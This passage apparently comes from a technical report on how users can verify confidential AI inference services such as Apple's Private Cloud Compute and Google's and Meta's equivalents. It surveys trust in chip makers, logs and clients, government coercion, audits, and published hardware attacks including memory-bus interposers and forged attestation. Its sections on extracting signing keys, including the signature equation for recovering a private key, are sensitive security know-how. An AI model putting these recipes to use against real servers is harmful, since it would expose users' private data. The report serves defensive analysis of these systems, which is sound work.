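| Verification service | Sign a favourable verdict on a bad report | Somebody else's check of the raw report | At once if the client does it, otherwise possibly never |
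| Cloud host | Little, if the hardware holds and somebody else verifies it | A failed check | Before the client sends the prompt |
| Software author | Log a release that copies prompts | Inspection of the release | Days to years |
| Log operator | Little, unless a dishonest server runs a release that the log hides | Witnesses, or a comparison of checkpoints | Before the client sends the prompt, if it requires witnesses |
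| Inspectors | Overlook harmful code or call it safe | A second inspection | Days to years |
| Client's author | Skip the checks, or send the text elsewhere | Inspection of the client | Weeks for a widely used app, possibly never for a web page |

A chip maker could give users false assurance through carelessness as well as fraud. In AI Engineer's hypothetical examples for Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC), Apple generates keys insecurely or gives every machine the same private key. Signatures made with those keys would still pass every check. Bednar (2026), in *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference*, considers deliberate fraud unlikely because a company like Intel would be risking its reputation to please a small inference provider. That argument is reasonable when a customer requests the fraud, but weaker when a government secretly orders it or someone bribes an employee.

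Apple is also the certificate authority for its own servers, so outsiders depend on the auditors of its signing ceremony. In the *2026 Apple PCC SOC 3 Report* (2026), signed on 25 June 2026, EY judged Apple's controls effective from May 2025 to April 2026. If an insider had obtained a false certificate in August 2025, the public would have waited about ten months for this opinion. EY did not examine Apple's phones and computers, or the physical security of the companies that rent data-centre space to Apple.

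A log operator cannot read a user's data just by adding a false entry, because a server still has to run the software that the entry describes. Meta would need Cloudflare's help to hide a release, because Cloudflare keeps the log. Apple could hide one without outside help, because it both writes PCC's software and runs the log. Witnesses can prevent a split view, but a stolen witness key is hard to detect because witnesses keep no history of the checkpoints they have signed, as transparency.dev's *Hardening Witnesses with Confidential Computing* explains.

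Inspection can fail because nobody does it. Transparency.dev compares a log to a shop's security cameras, which do not stop a thief if nobody is watching the footage. Inspectors may also receive false data. Apple says outsiders can use statistics to audit which nodes its load balancer picks, but Trail of Bits points out that an attacker who controls the load balancer could probably falsify those statistics, unless the auditors measure traffic on the network.

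### The program that does the checking

The client software handles the lawyer's settlement before it is encrypted, so the client's developer could steal the text without forging an attestation report or a log entry. The client could verify a genuine server correctly, show the lawyer a green tick, and send a second copy of the text to another address. A smaller change, such as adding one more trusted root key, might be enough, and a reviewer could mistake it for routine maintenance.

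Apple writes both PCC's server software and the program on the lawyer's Mac that checks it. When PCC moved into Google's data centres, Apple stressed that its devices would trust only PCC software that Apple had approved. This stops Google from substituting its own software, but it does not protect the lawyer from Apple.

A web page is riskier than an installed program because the server can send new code every time the page loads. Tinfoil Chat, for example, verifies Tinfoil's servers inside the user's browser (Servan-Schreiber and Berra, 2025, *Building a Browser-Native Verification Stack for Tinfoil*), but the verifier arrives with the page. Somebody who took over the web server could send a user an altered verifier once, then the normal one at the next reload.

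Servan-Schreiber and Berra acknowledge that users of such pages have to trust the server, read the code their browser has loaded, or host the application themselves. A web server could also deliver altered code under coercion without leaving traces, according to *Trust on Reload* (2026).

### Ways to keep the client honest

Installed apps make this attack harder. Rosenberg's *Improving the trustworthiness of Javascript on the Web* credits app stores with ensuring that nobody alters an app on the way to the user, that everyone gets the same app, and that there is a public record of its versions. To deceive the lawyer, the app's author would have to put the harmful code into an update that everyone receives, and researchers could compare that update with the previous version. A cautious user can also wait a few weeks before installing an update, but known flaws remain unrepaired during that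 time.

This protection is weaker with PCC because Apple also distributes the updates. Researchers can examine the updates their own devices receive, but they cannot tell from them whether the lawyer's Mac received the same ones.

With a fully open-source client, the lawyer's firm could have an expert read the code, build the program from it, and keep that version until the expert has reviewed the next one. It also helps if someone other than the operator writes the client. Bednar maintains one for Venice, an AI service whose encrypted option uses enclaves run by Phala. The program runs on the user's computer, checks an Intel TDX report, and encrypts each prompt to the key in that report. It is less convenient than Venice's ordinary interface. Venice cannot yet encrypt the structured messages that models use to operate software tools, so coding agents work for a few exchanges and then break.

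Bednar also found that an honest client can check only what the servers measure:

- The first server builds its program at start-up instead of running a fixed file, so its report does not identify the exact code.
- The operator may have added a key for remote login, and the report would not show it.
- The first server checks the next machine and records the result, but on Venice's route it does not stop if the check fails.
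- No report covers the program that runs the model, or the weights.

For web pages, the browser could do the checking. Rosenberg, Alkotob and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Trustworthiness of Javascript on the Web*, a conference talk, describe three systems. Code Verify, which Meta released in 2022, is a browser extension that hashes the scripts on pages such as WhatsApp's and compares them with a list whose root hash Cloudflare also holds. WEBCAT, from the Freedom of the Press Foundation, extends the idea to any site that takes part, and it blocks a page that does not match. Tinfoil is working to add WEBCAT to its chat page. The third system, WAICT, would build the check into browsers:

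1. The site publishes a manifest, a file that lists the hashes of its scripts and pages.
2. A transparency service adds the manifest's hash to a log, and witnesses sign the log's new state.
3. The site sends the browser the manifest, the proofs and the signatures along with the page.
4. The browser checks them and refuses to run any script that the manifest does not cover.

An attacker in control of the site could try to leave the scheme, send the lawyer harmful code, and rejoin. To make this detectable, browsers would carry a list of participating sites, and a site that left would have to prove that the log recorded its departure. Rosenberg writes that a site could also overwhelm its auditors by publishing 100,000 versions with every update, whereas eight valid versions at a time would be manageable.

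Users of a test version of Firefox can switch on a prototype of WAICT, which Mozilla's *Trustworthy JavaScript for the Open Web* (2026) describes as a work in progress. A harmful page that the site has logged would still run, and people would have to find it afterwards. The lawyer would also have to trust the browser's maker. If that maker is independent of the AI company, WAICT is still an improvement, because the AI company could no longer secretly change the page without help.

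### Signing under orders

Governments can demand that a company hand over its signing keys or use them on the government's behalf. *Apple, FBI, and Software Transparency* (Ford, 2016) discusses the FBI's demand in February 2016 that Apple create a special version of its iPhone software to help unlock a San Bernardino attacker's phone. Apple fought that demand publicly, but Ford was more worried about secret ones, and noted that the US government had already demanded the master keys of Lavabit, an encrypted email provider. A company can keep its signing key in hardware that prevents copying, but a government can still order the company to use the key.

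An AI operator under a secret order to capture the lawyer's settlement could sign a server release that copies the lawyer's prompts. The lawyer's laptop will accept this release only if it has been logged, so the operator would have to leave a permanent public entry. According to Ford, observers might then become suspicious if they saw two different files with the same version number, or a version that hardly anyone had received. If the service keeps requests anonymous, the release would also have to identify the lawyer from the text of the request, and inspectors might find the code that does this.

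The operator could have the settlement within minutes of logging the release, but Apple allows itself up to 90 days to publish the matching software. The log entry does not identify the target or mention a court order, and a skilled programmer could disguise the harmful code as an ordinary bug.

If the operator signs the release but leaves it out of the log, an honest client refuses to send the settlement. A thief who had stolen only the key for signing server software would fail for the same reason.

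An operator that also writes the client can comply less visibly by sending only the lawyer's laptop a signed update that makes the client accept one unlogged release. The server log does not change and its proofs remain valid, so researchers could examine every release in it and find nothing wrong. The evidence would be on the lawyer's laptop, where the next update might erase it.

Ford proposes that devices install an update only if the software's maker and a minimum number of independent witnesses in different countries have signed it. The witnesses could not necessarily tell whether an update was harmful, but the maker could no longer keep the update's existence secret. If a device instead waited until after installation to compare its update with other people's, the new software could disable the comparison, or an attacker could prevent it by keeping the device offline.

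Ford proposes hundreds or thousands of witnesses and a protocol that would compress their signatures into a single one that a phone can check quickly. A large group spread across many countries would be much harder to compel than the parties behind a web certificate. By Ford's count at the time, a government would have to coerce only three parties to forge a certificate that Chrome would accept: a certificate authority and two log operators.

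### Whether more vendors make the evidence safer

For PCC on Google Cloud, Apple requires at least two independent roots of trust for the most sensitive components. InfoQ concludes that an attacker who compromised only one of Intel, NVIDIA or Google could not break the chain of verification. flyingpenguin's critical blog post *Apple WWDC Announces Privacy Leap Off a Cliff* objects to a different risk, that PCC's promises now rest on parts from those three companies instead of Apple's own Secure Enclave.

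Suppose an attacker has a chance p of compromising each of n roots, and that these chances are independent. If all the roots must vouch for the same fact, such as the hash of the host's software, a forger has to compromise every one of them. The chance of this is

pⁿ.

If the client is satisfied with any one root, the forger needs only the weakest, and the chance is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With an illustrative p of 5%, the results are:

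| Number of roots | All must agree | Any one suffices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| 3 | 0.01% | 14.3% |

Browsers accept a website certificate from any authority on their list, and AI clients may apply a similar rule to attestation reports. Tinfoil's verifier, for example, accepts reports from AMD or Intel processors. A forger with a stolen AMD key might therefore imitate a Tinfoil server that runs on Intel, unless the client knows which processor to expect.

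Requiring several attestation reports protects a client against a forged one only if reports from two roots of trust cover the same component. Intel's report covers the virtual machine, and NVIDIA's covers the GPU. Someone who stole NVIDIA's certificate-signing keys could therefore present a fake GPU with a valid report, and Intel's genuine report would not reveal the fake. That one forgery would be enough to deceive a client that requires both reports to pass.

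It also does nothing about flaws in the processor, the GPU, or the software that connects them. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 issues, eight of them high-severity, in Meta's service, which combines AMD and NVIDIA hardware. That count does not show how many of the issues came from using two suppliers.

The calculation also assumes that the roots fail independently. Apple, Google, Intel and NVIDIA are all American companies, so one government could pressure all four. InfoQ quotes systems architect Jonathan Sandhu asking what would happen if Google had to comply with a government request that Apple would not have to obey. Google cannot approve PCC software, so it would probably need to attack the hardware to read a user's request, for example by extracting a key from a chip. An order to Apple would be more effective,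 because Apple approves the server software and writes the client, and adding chip makers as roots of trust does not limit what Apple can do.

### What outside verifiers add

A cloud host that also verifies its own machines has more power to deceive users than one that only runs them. Google's *Don't Trust, Verify* describes a design in which the client receives a statement about a machine in Google's cloud, signed by Google's attestation service. If that service signed a false statement, an unprotected machine could pass as a protected one. According to Google Cloud, some customers in healthcare and other regulated fields may need a verifier that is independent of the host.

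Intel Trust Authority can fill this role for Google's Confidential Space. According to Lugani and Narjala, Intel checks the machine before it receives the customer's decryption keys. But if the machine has an Intel processor, Intel both makes the chip and checks the chip's report.

DigiCert, which issues website certificates, announced another service with Google Cloud on 23 June 2026. DigiCert (2026) presents itself as a neutral root of trust that will independently vouch for machines and software in Google's cloud. InfoQ mentions the service in its article on Apple's move to Google, but DigiCert's announcement does not mention Apple.

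The announcement also does not explain what DigiCert examines before it signs, which determines how much the service adds. If DigiCert checks the chips' raw reports against reference values it obtained independently, a dishonest Google employee could not make a bad machine look good without DigiCert's help. If it signs measurements that Google supplies, its signature shows little more than that Google supplied them. Clients would also have to require both DigiCert's signature and the chip maker's. If they accepted either one alone, a forger could also succeed by stealing DigiCert's key.

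Other outsiders test services they have no role in running. Andrew Miller, who wrote *Is private inference real yet?* as amiller, maintains a public registry that re-checks providers' attestations every day and scores them on eight layers. Bednar puts the number of providers at about twenty. The registry could reveal within a day that a provider had stopped supplying valid evidence, but a provider could send the registry's requests to a better machine than the one that serves the lawyer.

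Miller adds judgements that the automated tests cannot make, such as whether upgrades are transparent and whether there are backdoors. The resulting verdicts apply only if the user's client encrypts requests all the way to attested machines, so a good verdict does not cover someone who opens the same provider's ordinary web page.

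## Attacks on the hardware that signs the evidence

The lawyer's laptop accepts an attestation report because only a genuine chip should hold the key that signed it. An attacker who copies that key can run any program on an ordinary computer, fill in a report with the hashes of an approved release, and sign it. The signature, certificate chain, nonce and log entry all pass the laptop's checks. The report can also contain the attacker's own encryption key, in which case the laptop encrypts the settlement so that the attacker can read it.

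An extracted signing key therefore does far more harm than a leaked prompt. An attacker who breaks into a server's memory can read the documents passing through that server until the break-in ends. With a stolen key, an attacker can forge reports on any computer and deceive every client that accepts that type of chip, until someone discovers the theft and revokes the key. The transparency log doesn't reveal the forgery, because the release named in the report is in the log, even though the attacker's computer isn't running it.

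### Recovering a key from encrypted memory

A server's processor keeps most of its data in separate memory modules and encrypts confidential data before sending it there. On current processors, writing the same data to the same address twice produces the same ciphertext both times. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) traces the 2025 attacks to this property. Someone watching the memory traffic cannot decrypt it directly, but can see when a value repeats and sometimes work out which value it is.

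Intel's older SGX design for PCs did not have this weakness, because the ciphertext changed with every write. SGX isolates a single program instead of a whole virtual machine. According to *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), the change to repeating ciphertext came with an effort to raise protected memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte.

Repetition is most dangerous while the processor is signing. Each signature uses a fresh secret number k. If d is the private key, h the hash of the message, n a public constant, and r and s the two halves of the signature, then

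s = (h + r·d) / k mod n.

Division here means multiplying by the inverse modulo n. Anyone who receives the signed report knows everything in this equation except d and k, so a person who learns k can calculate the private key:

d = (s·k − h) / r mod n.

Chuang and colleagues worked out k by recognising repeated ciphertexts while an Intel server was signing. One signature was enough.

### Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail

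All three attacks published in 2025 use an interposer between a memory module and its slot. The attacker has to open the server to install it.

| | Battering RAM | WireTap | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory type | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5, the newer type |
| Processors | Intel's third-generation Xeon, and AMD servers with SEV-SNP | Intel's third-generation Xeon | Intel's fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6, and AMD's Zen 5 |
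| Cost of equipment | Under €50 | Under $1,000 | Under $1,000 |
| Method | Redirects memory traffic | Records memory traffic | Records memory traffic |
| Result | Reading, corrupting and replaying protected memory | The key that signs SGX reports | The Intel key behind SGX and TDX reports, and keys inside AMD virtual machines |

Battering RAM followed BadRAM, a 2024 attack that made two addresses point to the same memory location. Intel and AMD responded with software fixes, but according to KU Leuven, where the researchers work, the underlying hardware remained exposed. The researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that Battering RAM's interposer behaves normally while the server starts and only later begins redirecting addresses.

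Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed WireTap. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that its interposer could be built from second-hand electronics. Briefly's digest of that article, also titled *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*, reports that extracting the key takes about 45 minutes. The researchers then used forged reports to obtain encryption keys from two blockchain networks, Phala and Secret, and decrypt data held across them.

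TEE.fail, from the same two universities, extended the attack to current servers. Earlier researchers had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues used tweezers, a soldering iron and an outdated logic analyser, an instrument for recording digital signals. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes TEE.fail as a three-minute attack. The setup could record only one memory channel, so the researchers also had to control the operating system's kernel to place the right data on that channel. This requirement would seriously hinder a burglar but not the server's owner, who already controls the kernel.

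The Intel machine the researchers attacked had the status "UpToDate", which means it had all of Intel's security updates, so a client cannot avoid this attack by insisting on updated machines. The researchers took the key that Intel certifies for each server from that machine, used it to approve their own signing keys, and could then sign any SGX or TDX report.

The result for AMD was narrower. AMD's newest processors hide a confidential virtual machine's ciphertext from the host's software, but an interposer can still record it on the wires. The researchers extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a common encryption library, running inside such a virtual machine, but they do not report extracting the key that signs AMD's attestation reports, which AMD handles in a separate security processor. However, an AI server's virtual machine also holds valuable keys, including the one that decrypts incoming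 prompts.

The researchers also obtained the master key shared by every validator in the Secret network, meaning every computer that checks its transactions. They did this by extracting a private key from one validator, without forging any report. If an AI service gave all its servers the same decryption key, an attacker could similarly obtain it by compromising one server.

### Passing off another computer's GPU

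Chuang and colleagues also got past NVIDIA's attestation without breaking a GPU's key. They attacked dstack, Phala's toolkit for running programs in Intel TDX virtual machines, and presented a genuine NVIDIA report from a different computer as their own. Two applications, one for hosting programming notebooks and one for chatting with a language model, passed NVIDIA's attestation while running with no hardware protection.

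The CPU's report contains the hash that links it to the GPU's report. An attacker with a stolen Intel key can forge the CPU's report and insert the hash of any GPU report. Both signatures and the hash would then pass the checks on the lawyer's laptop, while an unprotected machine was reading the settlement and perhaps running a cheaper model.

Checks on the driver fail in the same way. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* recommends Secure Boot so that the virtual machine loads only signed drivers, but an attacker who can forge the CPU's evidence can also claim that Secure Boot was on.

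The evidence lacks a statement signed by the GPU about which processor is using it. Having the GPU sign a public key supplied by the virtual machine would not be enough, because an attacker could rent a confidential GPU from a cloud company and have it sign any key. The GPU would need to check the processor's identity itself and include it in its report. The laptop could then compare that identity with the one in the CPU's report, and the two would not match if the GPU report came from a rented GPU.

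The IETF draft on joint evidence for TDX and NVIDIA GPUs standardises how a verifier reports such a link, but a link made only by software on the CPU side still fails if somebody steals the CPU's key. Until GPUs can sign the link themselves, an operator could publish a list of the GPUs installed in each server, and clients could reject any other pairing.

Even a link signed by the GPU would not stop an attacker who owns both a genuine GPU and the processor whose key has leaked, because the attacker can read the prompt on the processor before it reaches the GPU. NVIDIA cannot solve this by revoking certificates, since the GPU's key is still secret and its report is accurate.

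### Attacks that need no physical access

Clients normally detect outdated AMD firmware from the version in the attestation report. AMD designed its signing keys so that a broken old version could not pretend to be a new one. Each chip has a secret root seed, and the seed for each firmware version is the hash of the seed for the next:

S(v − 1) = H(S(v)).

In simplified form, version 5 firmware receives the seed S(5). It can compute the seeds for versions 4 and below, but it would have to reverse the hash function to get the seed for version 6.

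Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, used only software to extract the root seed from AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP. They first ran their own code on the chip's security processor by exploiting a flaw that AMD had disclosed in 2021. AMD had stopped software from reading the fuses that store the seed, but not from writing to them, and write access was enough to recover the seed. Anyone who has the seed can sign a report for any firmware version.

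AMD's response does not address the main problem, which is that a malicious host can install old firmware that lacks the fix. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* calls the first step a legacy attack that is impossible on firmware released since 2021, and AMD told the researchers that the second step needed no action because it depends on the first. The version in the attestation report is supposed to reveal old firmware, but an attacker with the root seed can put any version there. Clients can protect themselves by refusing Milan processors.

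Other flaws let a host interfere with a virtual machine without forging a report. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* reports that a missing check on some Zen 5 processors let an administrator change how the processor routes certain memory requests. AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* describes how a host could corrupt the stack pointer, which tells a program where its working data is. AMD released or scheduled firmware fixes for both. In June 2026 it disclosed another flaw that could let a host make the security processor work from outdated copies of data, according to Thomas-Krenn's *AMD Security Vulnerabilities* (2026).

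A fix protects the lawyer only if the laptop can verify that the server has it. AMD processors had a flaw in how they check updates to their microcode, the low-level instructions built into the processor, and AMD made the fix visible in the attestation report.

On Intel TDX, a malicious host can recover a user's prompt by watching which parts of memory the server reads while it splits the text into tokens. In work published in May 2026, researchers reliably reconstructed prompts from a single recording of these accesses. The host doesn't need a stolen key or an interposer, and it never sees the contents of the memory. A tokenizer whose memory accesses do not depend on the text would prevent this for now, but a lasting solution would probably require changes to TDX.

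The leaks found between the CPU and GPU are less direct. Gu and colleagues found that NVIDIA's driver encrypts the contents of its commands to an H100 but lets the host read and write some information about the command queue. A host could see when commands run, and perhaps repeat, reorder or drop some of them. The timing of some transfers also hinted at their size. The researchers reported this to NVIDIA and recommended encrypting the queue information too. They could not determine whether the path that carries prompts and weights has similar leaks, because NVIDIA's software for it is closed.

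Customers who share a GPU can also spy on each other. *PAGE404* (2026) tested NVIDIA's GH200, which combines a processor and a GPU, with customers on separate partitions of the GPU. By timing how the chip moved data between its two memories, a spy could estimate the number of tokens a neighbour's language model had processed, with an average error of 4.6 tokens. The spy could also learn something about the work of a neighbour who used only the processor. NVIDIA acknowledged the findings. A service can prevent this kind of spying by giving each virtual machine a whole GH200.

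Severity scores are a poor guide to these risks. Slides from July 2026 by Sardar (2026) list no entry for WireTap or TEE.fail in CVE, the public catalogue of security flaws. The highest score listed, 7.5 out of 10, is for a flaw in software that ties attestation to an encrypted connection. Sakurai explains that an attacker could use the evidence from one connection in another and read the traffic on both. Services that put a hash of the server's certificate in the report are much safer than those that include only a nonce, because the hash means an attacker also needs a stolen private key.

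### When physical attacks are "out of scope"

In response to TEE.fail, Intel and AMD both said they do not promise protection against this kind of attack. Intel's response, *TEE.fail* (2025), says the research does not change its earlier position, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says it plans no fix. Intel could not easily fix the processors it has already sold. It indicated to Chuang and colleagues that a microcode update cannot change how those processors encrypt memory.

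AMD sometimes fixes flaws that its stated protections don't cover. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) describes a flaw that could let someone with physical access run their own code on the security processor. AMD began releasing firmware fixes in November 2025 as an extra precaution.

The vendors' reply accurately describes what they sell. How much it should reassure the lawyer depends on who can open the server.

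*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to the technology, points out that when the AI company owns the building, the security model trusts the company to guard the hardware but assumes that its host software may be hostile. The lawyer wanted evidence instead of the company's word, but still has to take its word that nobody has installed an interposer. Attestation remains useful against outside hackers and remote administrators, as long as they cannot exploit a software flaw. It cannot protect the lawyer from a company determined to read the settlement, but it makes secret access harder, because somebody has to handle the server and may leave a device behind.

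The vendors' position is more convincing if the AI company rents its servers from a cloud provider. The AI company then controls the software but cannot open the machines, and the cloud provider, which can, risks losing customers and being sued if it is caught tampering with them. Rezabek et al. (2026) argue that in an ordinary cloud, the parties are the same company or have contracts they can enforce in court, so the boundary between host and virtual machine does not separate adversaries. This argument applies to the AI company, which has such a contract, but the lawyer probably has no contract with the cloud provider and may not know which provider it is.

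The lawyer also needs evidence that the server is in the provider's building, since a genuine chip could be anywhere. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* therefore treats custody of the machine separately from memory encryption and software attestation. Custody matters most on blockchain networks that let anyone join with their own computer, where Chuang and colleagues found most of their examples.

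### Revoking a stolen key

Once a chip maker knows that someone has extracted a key, it can revoke the key's certificate, and clients that check for revocation will reject the forged reports. But extraction is hard to detect, because a forged report carries the same kind of signature as a genuine one and the attacker can remove the interposer afterwards.

Revocation can also be slow, because somebody has to report the chip to its maker and wait for the maker to act. Sakurai proposes that the machine's owner keep a separate revocation list, which the owner can update immediately. Revocation is still necessary after a firmware update. Intel's certified keys change with security updates, but an attacker who still has access to the server can extract the new key too. On AMD's Milan processors, an attacker who has the root seed can get the keys for every firmware version.

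### Proving where a machine is

Each server processor targeted by these attacks has a unique chip ID, and the chip maker's certificate ties the signing key to that ID. Someone who steals a key can therefore impersonate only the chip it came from. If a user's laptop accepts only chips on a list of machines in guarded buildings, it will reject a key stolen from a server that isn't on the list. Sakurai compares several ways to build such a list.

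| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Processors | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD's VLEK | AMD, which gives a cloud provider its own signing keys | AMD | Intended for cloud providers |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The owner | Intel | Works only with Intel's technologies |
| TEE Anchor | The owner | Intel, AMD and Arm | Users must trust the owner's physical security |
| Data Center Execution Assurance | The cloud provider, through a TPM security chip or its software version | Confidential virtual machines linked to a TPM | Slower, and flaws in the TPM can undermine it |
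| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Several organisations, by majority vote | Any with a chip ID | Registering a machine is expensive |

Sakurai designed TEE Anchor, so the comparison is not neutral. Checking the owner's certificate added only about 5 milliseconds to the verification of a TDX report. According to Sakurai, *Proof of Cloud* (2025), which proposed Data Center Execution Assurance, reported that a TPM took 300 to 550 milliseconds to produce its evidence. The Proof of Cloud Alliance's process requires more work for each machine. Its members may visit the site or attach radio tags that show tampering, and they record the result in a shared append-only registry.

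A list compiled by the owner gives the lawyer little assurance if the owner is under suspicion. When a company runs its AI service in its own building, a registry kept by independent organisations gives more assurance, provided they inspect the machines again after registering them. A ledger such as Apple's, which covers its servers at Google, can be kept by a company other than the building's owner.

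These lists show where a chip is supposed to be, but they don't stop someone from using a copied key elsewhere. A repair technician who had a listed server open for an hour could copy its key and sign reports at home that would still show an approved chip ID. Sakurai excludes this case and makes the organisation responsible for preventing it. When owners install a new Intel server, they can at least reset the information used for attestation, in case someone tampered with it during delivery. They can also remove machines from the list when they sell them. The schemes in the table identify processors, so stopping a borrowed GPU report also requires a list of GPUs.

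### Detecting tampering and steering

Software in the server cannot reliably detect an interposer, because the checks introduced after BadRAM run at start-up and Battering RAM activates only after they have finished. A seal or tamper switch can show that someone opened the case, but in the operator's own building the alarm goes to the operator, so an outside inspector would need to receive it too. Opening a GPU is harder than opening a server. Gu and colleagues note that reaching the unencrypted memory inside an H100's package carries a high risk of destroying the chip.

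Limiting what an attacker gains from one stolen key also helps. Apple's defence against targeting does this by making it hard to steer a chosen user's request to a compromised server. Sakurai describes a related attack in which an attacker diverts a connection to another machine running identical software, so every measurement still matches.

Chip IDs could help expose large-scale steering. The attacker can run copies of the fake server on many computers, but every copy has to present the same chip ID. If clients compared the IDs they received and one chip appeared far more often than the rest, investigators would know which machine to examine. They would probably miss an attacker who diverted only the lawyer's request, so the service also needs to keep requests anonymous.

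A law firm with its own deployment, such as Cohere sells, cannot rely on anonymity. Chuang and colleagues mention a stricter option that would suit the firm, which is to accept only particular processors known to be in secure places. The firm could agree on a short list of chip IDs with the cloud provider, and its software could refuse to send documents to any other machine.

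## What audits and bug hunters have found

Stealing a chip's signing key usually takes physical access to a server or an unusual flaw in the chip. Mistakes in the software around the chip can be easier to exploit. Apple, Google and Meta have paid outsiders to examine their services, and other researchers have investigated independently. Some of the flaws they found could have exposed a user's text even though every attestation check passed.

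### A flaw in how Apple's servers start

Apple awarded $150,000 to a researcher called Drinor for finding a flaw in Private Cloud Compute (PCC), according to Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026). Drinor did the research for Sentry, a security company. The flaw is publicly catalogued as CVE-2026-20685.

The flaw was in darwin-init, the first program to run when a PCC node starts. It runs with full privileges and sets up the node in three steps:

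1. It reads the node's configuration, which lists the bundles of software to install.
2. It downloads each bundle and unpacks it into a temporary folder.
3. It installs the bundles and restarts the node's services.

darwin-init had a path traversal flaw in how it handled some types of bundle. It added each file's name to the temporary folder's path without checking the name. A name could include instructions to go up several folders, so a malicious bundle could place a file almost anywhere darwin-init could write.

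Two other checks could have stopped the attack. Apple's code called a function to validate the configuration, but that function was empty in the published source. The configuration can also include a hash for each bundle, but the hash is optional, so an attacker who writes the configuration can leave it out.

Drinor used the flaw to write files during start-up and redirect the node's telemetry (logs and performance data) to another server. An attacker would first need to supply the node's configuration. A stranger on the internet could not normally do this, but a dishonest employee or an intruder who controlled the setup of Apple's servers might. The flaw therefore weakened Apple's promise that its own staff cannot bypass PCC's protections.

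Attestation might not have revealed the attack. The vulnerable darwin-init was part of Apple's approved software, so its hash would have matched the log. It is unclear whether the node also measured the attacker's configuration or the files that configuration added. If it did not, the lawyer's Mac could not have detected anything wrong. According to Sentry, darwin-init writes to the part of the disk that holds changeable data. PCC nodes refuse to run unsigned programs, but this restriction does not cover altered settings files.

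It is also unclear whether the attacker could have read the lawyer's settlement. Apple designed PCC's telemetry to contain only preset fields, so someone who received it would not necessarily see any prompts. The reward equals Apple's maximum for gaining access to a user's request or other sensitive information from a privileged position in the network. This suggests Apple took the flaw seriously but does not prove that requests were exposed.

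The case mostly supports publishing server software. Drinor used Apple's Virtual Research Environment to find the flaw, and anyone can see the empty function in the published source. Insiders were best placed to exploit it, and some of them could probably read the code anyway, so publication helped outside researchers more than it helped insiders.

But an intruder who had reached Apple's setup systems without access to its source code could also have learned of the mistake from the published version. Publication didn't guarantee quick discovery either. Apple's repository has been public since October 2024, so if the function was empty from the start, it was probably public for more than a year before anyone reported it.

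### The audit of Apple's server certificates

Researchers cannot use Apple's published software to check the physical servers, so Apple pays an auditor to examine how it certifies them. Apple publishes a report every quarter covering the previous twelve months. In the report for May 2025 to April 2026, the auditor gives a favourable opinion on Apple's controls.

The auditors studied Apple's policies and tested whether its controls worked throughout the period. One important control is the program that checks each server before Apple signs its certificate. According to Apple's description, published with EY's opinion, testing this program involves watching it run and repeating its checks. The program can run a single check on a single server and list the internal records it used, so an auditor can look them up by hand.

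The favourable audit opinion is good evidence that Apple followed its procedures, but checking procedures is different from searching the code for errors, so a flaw like the one in darwin-init could still exist. The public report gives only an overall opinion and doesn't list smaller problems or fixes.

The auditors did not cover physical security in rented data centres. For that, Apple obtains the landlords' audit reports once a year. Apple also says the auditors give no assurance about the performance or integrity of its AI services. The lawyer therefore cannot use the audit to find out which model wrote a summary or whether the software handled the settlement properly.

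The audit also does not cover PCC's move to Google Cloud. The audit period ended more than a month before Apple announced the move, and the auditors examined a system that uses Apple's chips.

EY intends the report for Apple, members of Apple's security research device programme and business customers. Other people can read it under conditions that bar them from relying on it. These would probably apply to a lawyer who uses PCC on a personal Mac.

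### Google's service

Google hired NCC Group to review Private AI Compute. Ten consultants spent 100 person-days on the work in 2025, 15 of them on the public summary. NCC Group studied the system's architecture and read all the source code of the front-end server, which receives users' requests. It also reviewed the encryption library, the relay that hides users' IP addresses, and the transparency log.

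The consultants could not inspect everything themselves. For example, a crashing program often saves a copy of its memory, which could include the lawyer's meeting transcript. Google had turned this off, but the consultants lacked permission to check, so Google shared a screen and crashed three programs to show them that no copy appeared. The consultants only briefly reviewed the more than 370 internal services that Google's servers could contact.

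They reported eleven findings, none rated high or critical. Two of the three medium-risk findings could let an attacker exhaust a program's memory, which would interrupt the service without revealing any data.

The third could reveal who sent a request. A phone identifies itself to Google when it asks for an anonymous token, and its request arrives through the relay shortly afterwards. If few other people were using the service at that moment, someone who could see both events might match them by time. The size of a request can also help identify a user. For example, a lawyer who regularly sends long documents would be easier to recognise than someone who sends short messages.

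NCC Group considered timing the most prominent privacy risk, because one dishonest insider might be able to exploit it with little chance of detection. Google called the risk theoretical and said that traffic from many users makes it hard to match a request to a person. It was also developing a mitigation. The public summary lists all eleven findings as reported, and Google was still working on fixes when it came out.

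The review also showed how much users depend on Google's internal systems. Google's technical brief describes the phone as checking the front-end server's attestation, but NCC Group describes a less direct arrangement:

1. The phone encrypts its data to a public key built into its software.
2. A Google key service holds the matching private key and uses it only on behalf of servers that present a valid permission token.
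3. Google's central scheduler issues that token after checking the server's attestation.

If Google as a company decided to issue a token to a server that copied transcripts, the phone would still send its data there. The relay would make it harder to identify the lawyer but would not protect the text. The consultants thought Google would inevitably have some such power, because it designs the chips that process the unencrypted data. They concluded that users were well protected against rogue employees, but not against Google as a whole.

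The review excluded the phone apps and the AMD-based platform that isolates the servers.

### Meta's service

Meta paid for two reviews of Private Processing, which summarises WhatsApp messages. The more critical one, Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), lists 28 findings from 12 weeks of effort before the service launched.

| Severity | Google's service, reviewed by NCC Group | Meta's service, reviewed by Trail of Bits |
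|---|---|---|
| High | 0 | 8 |
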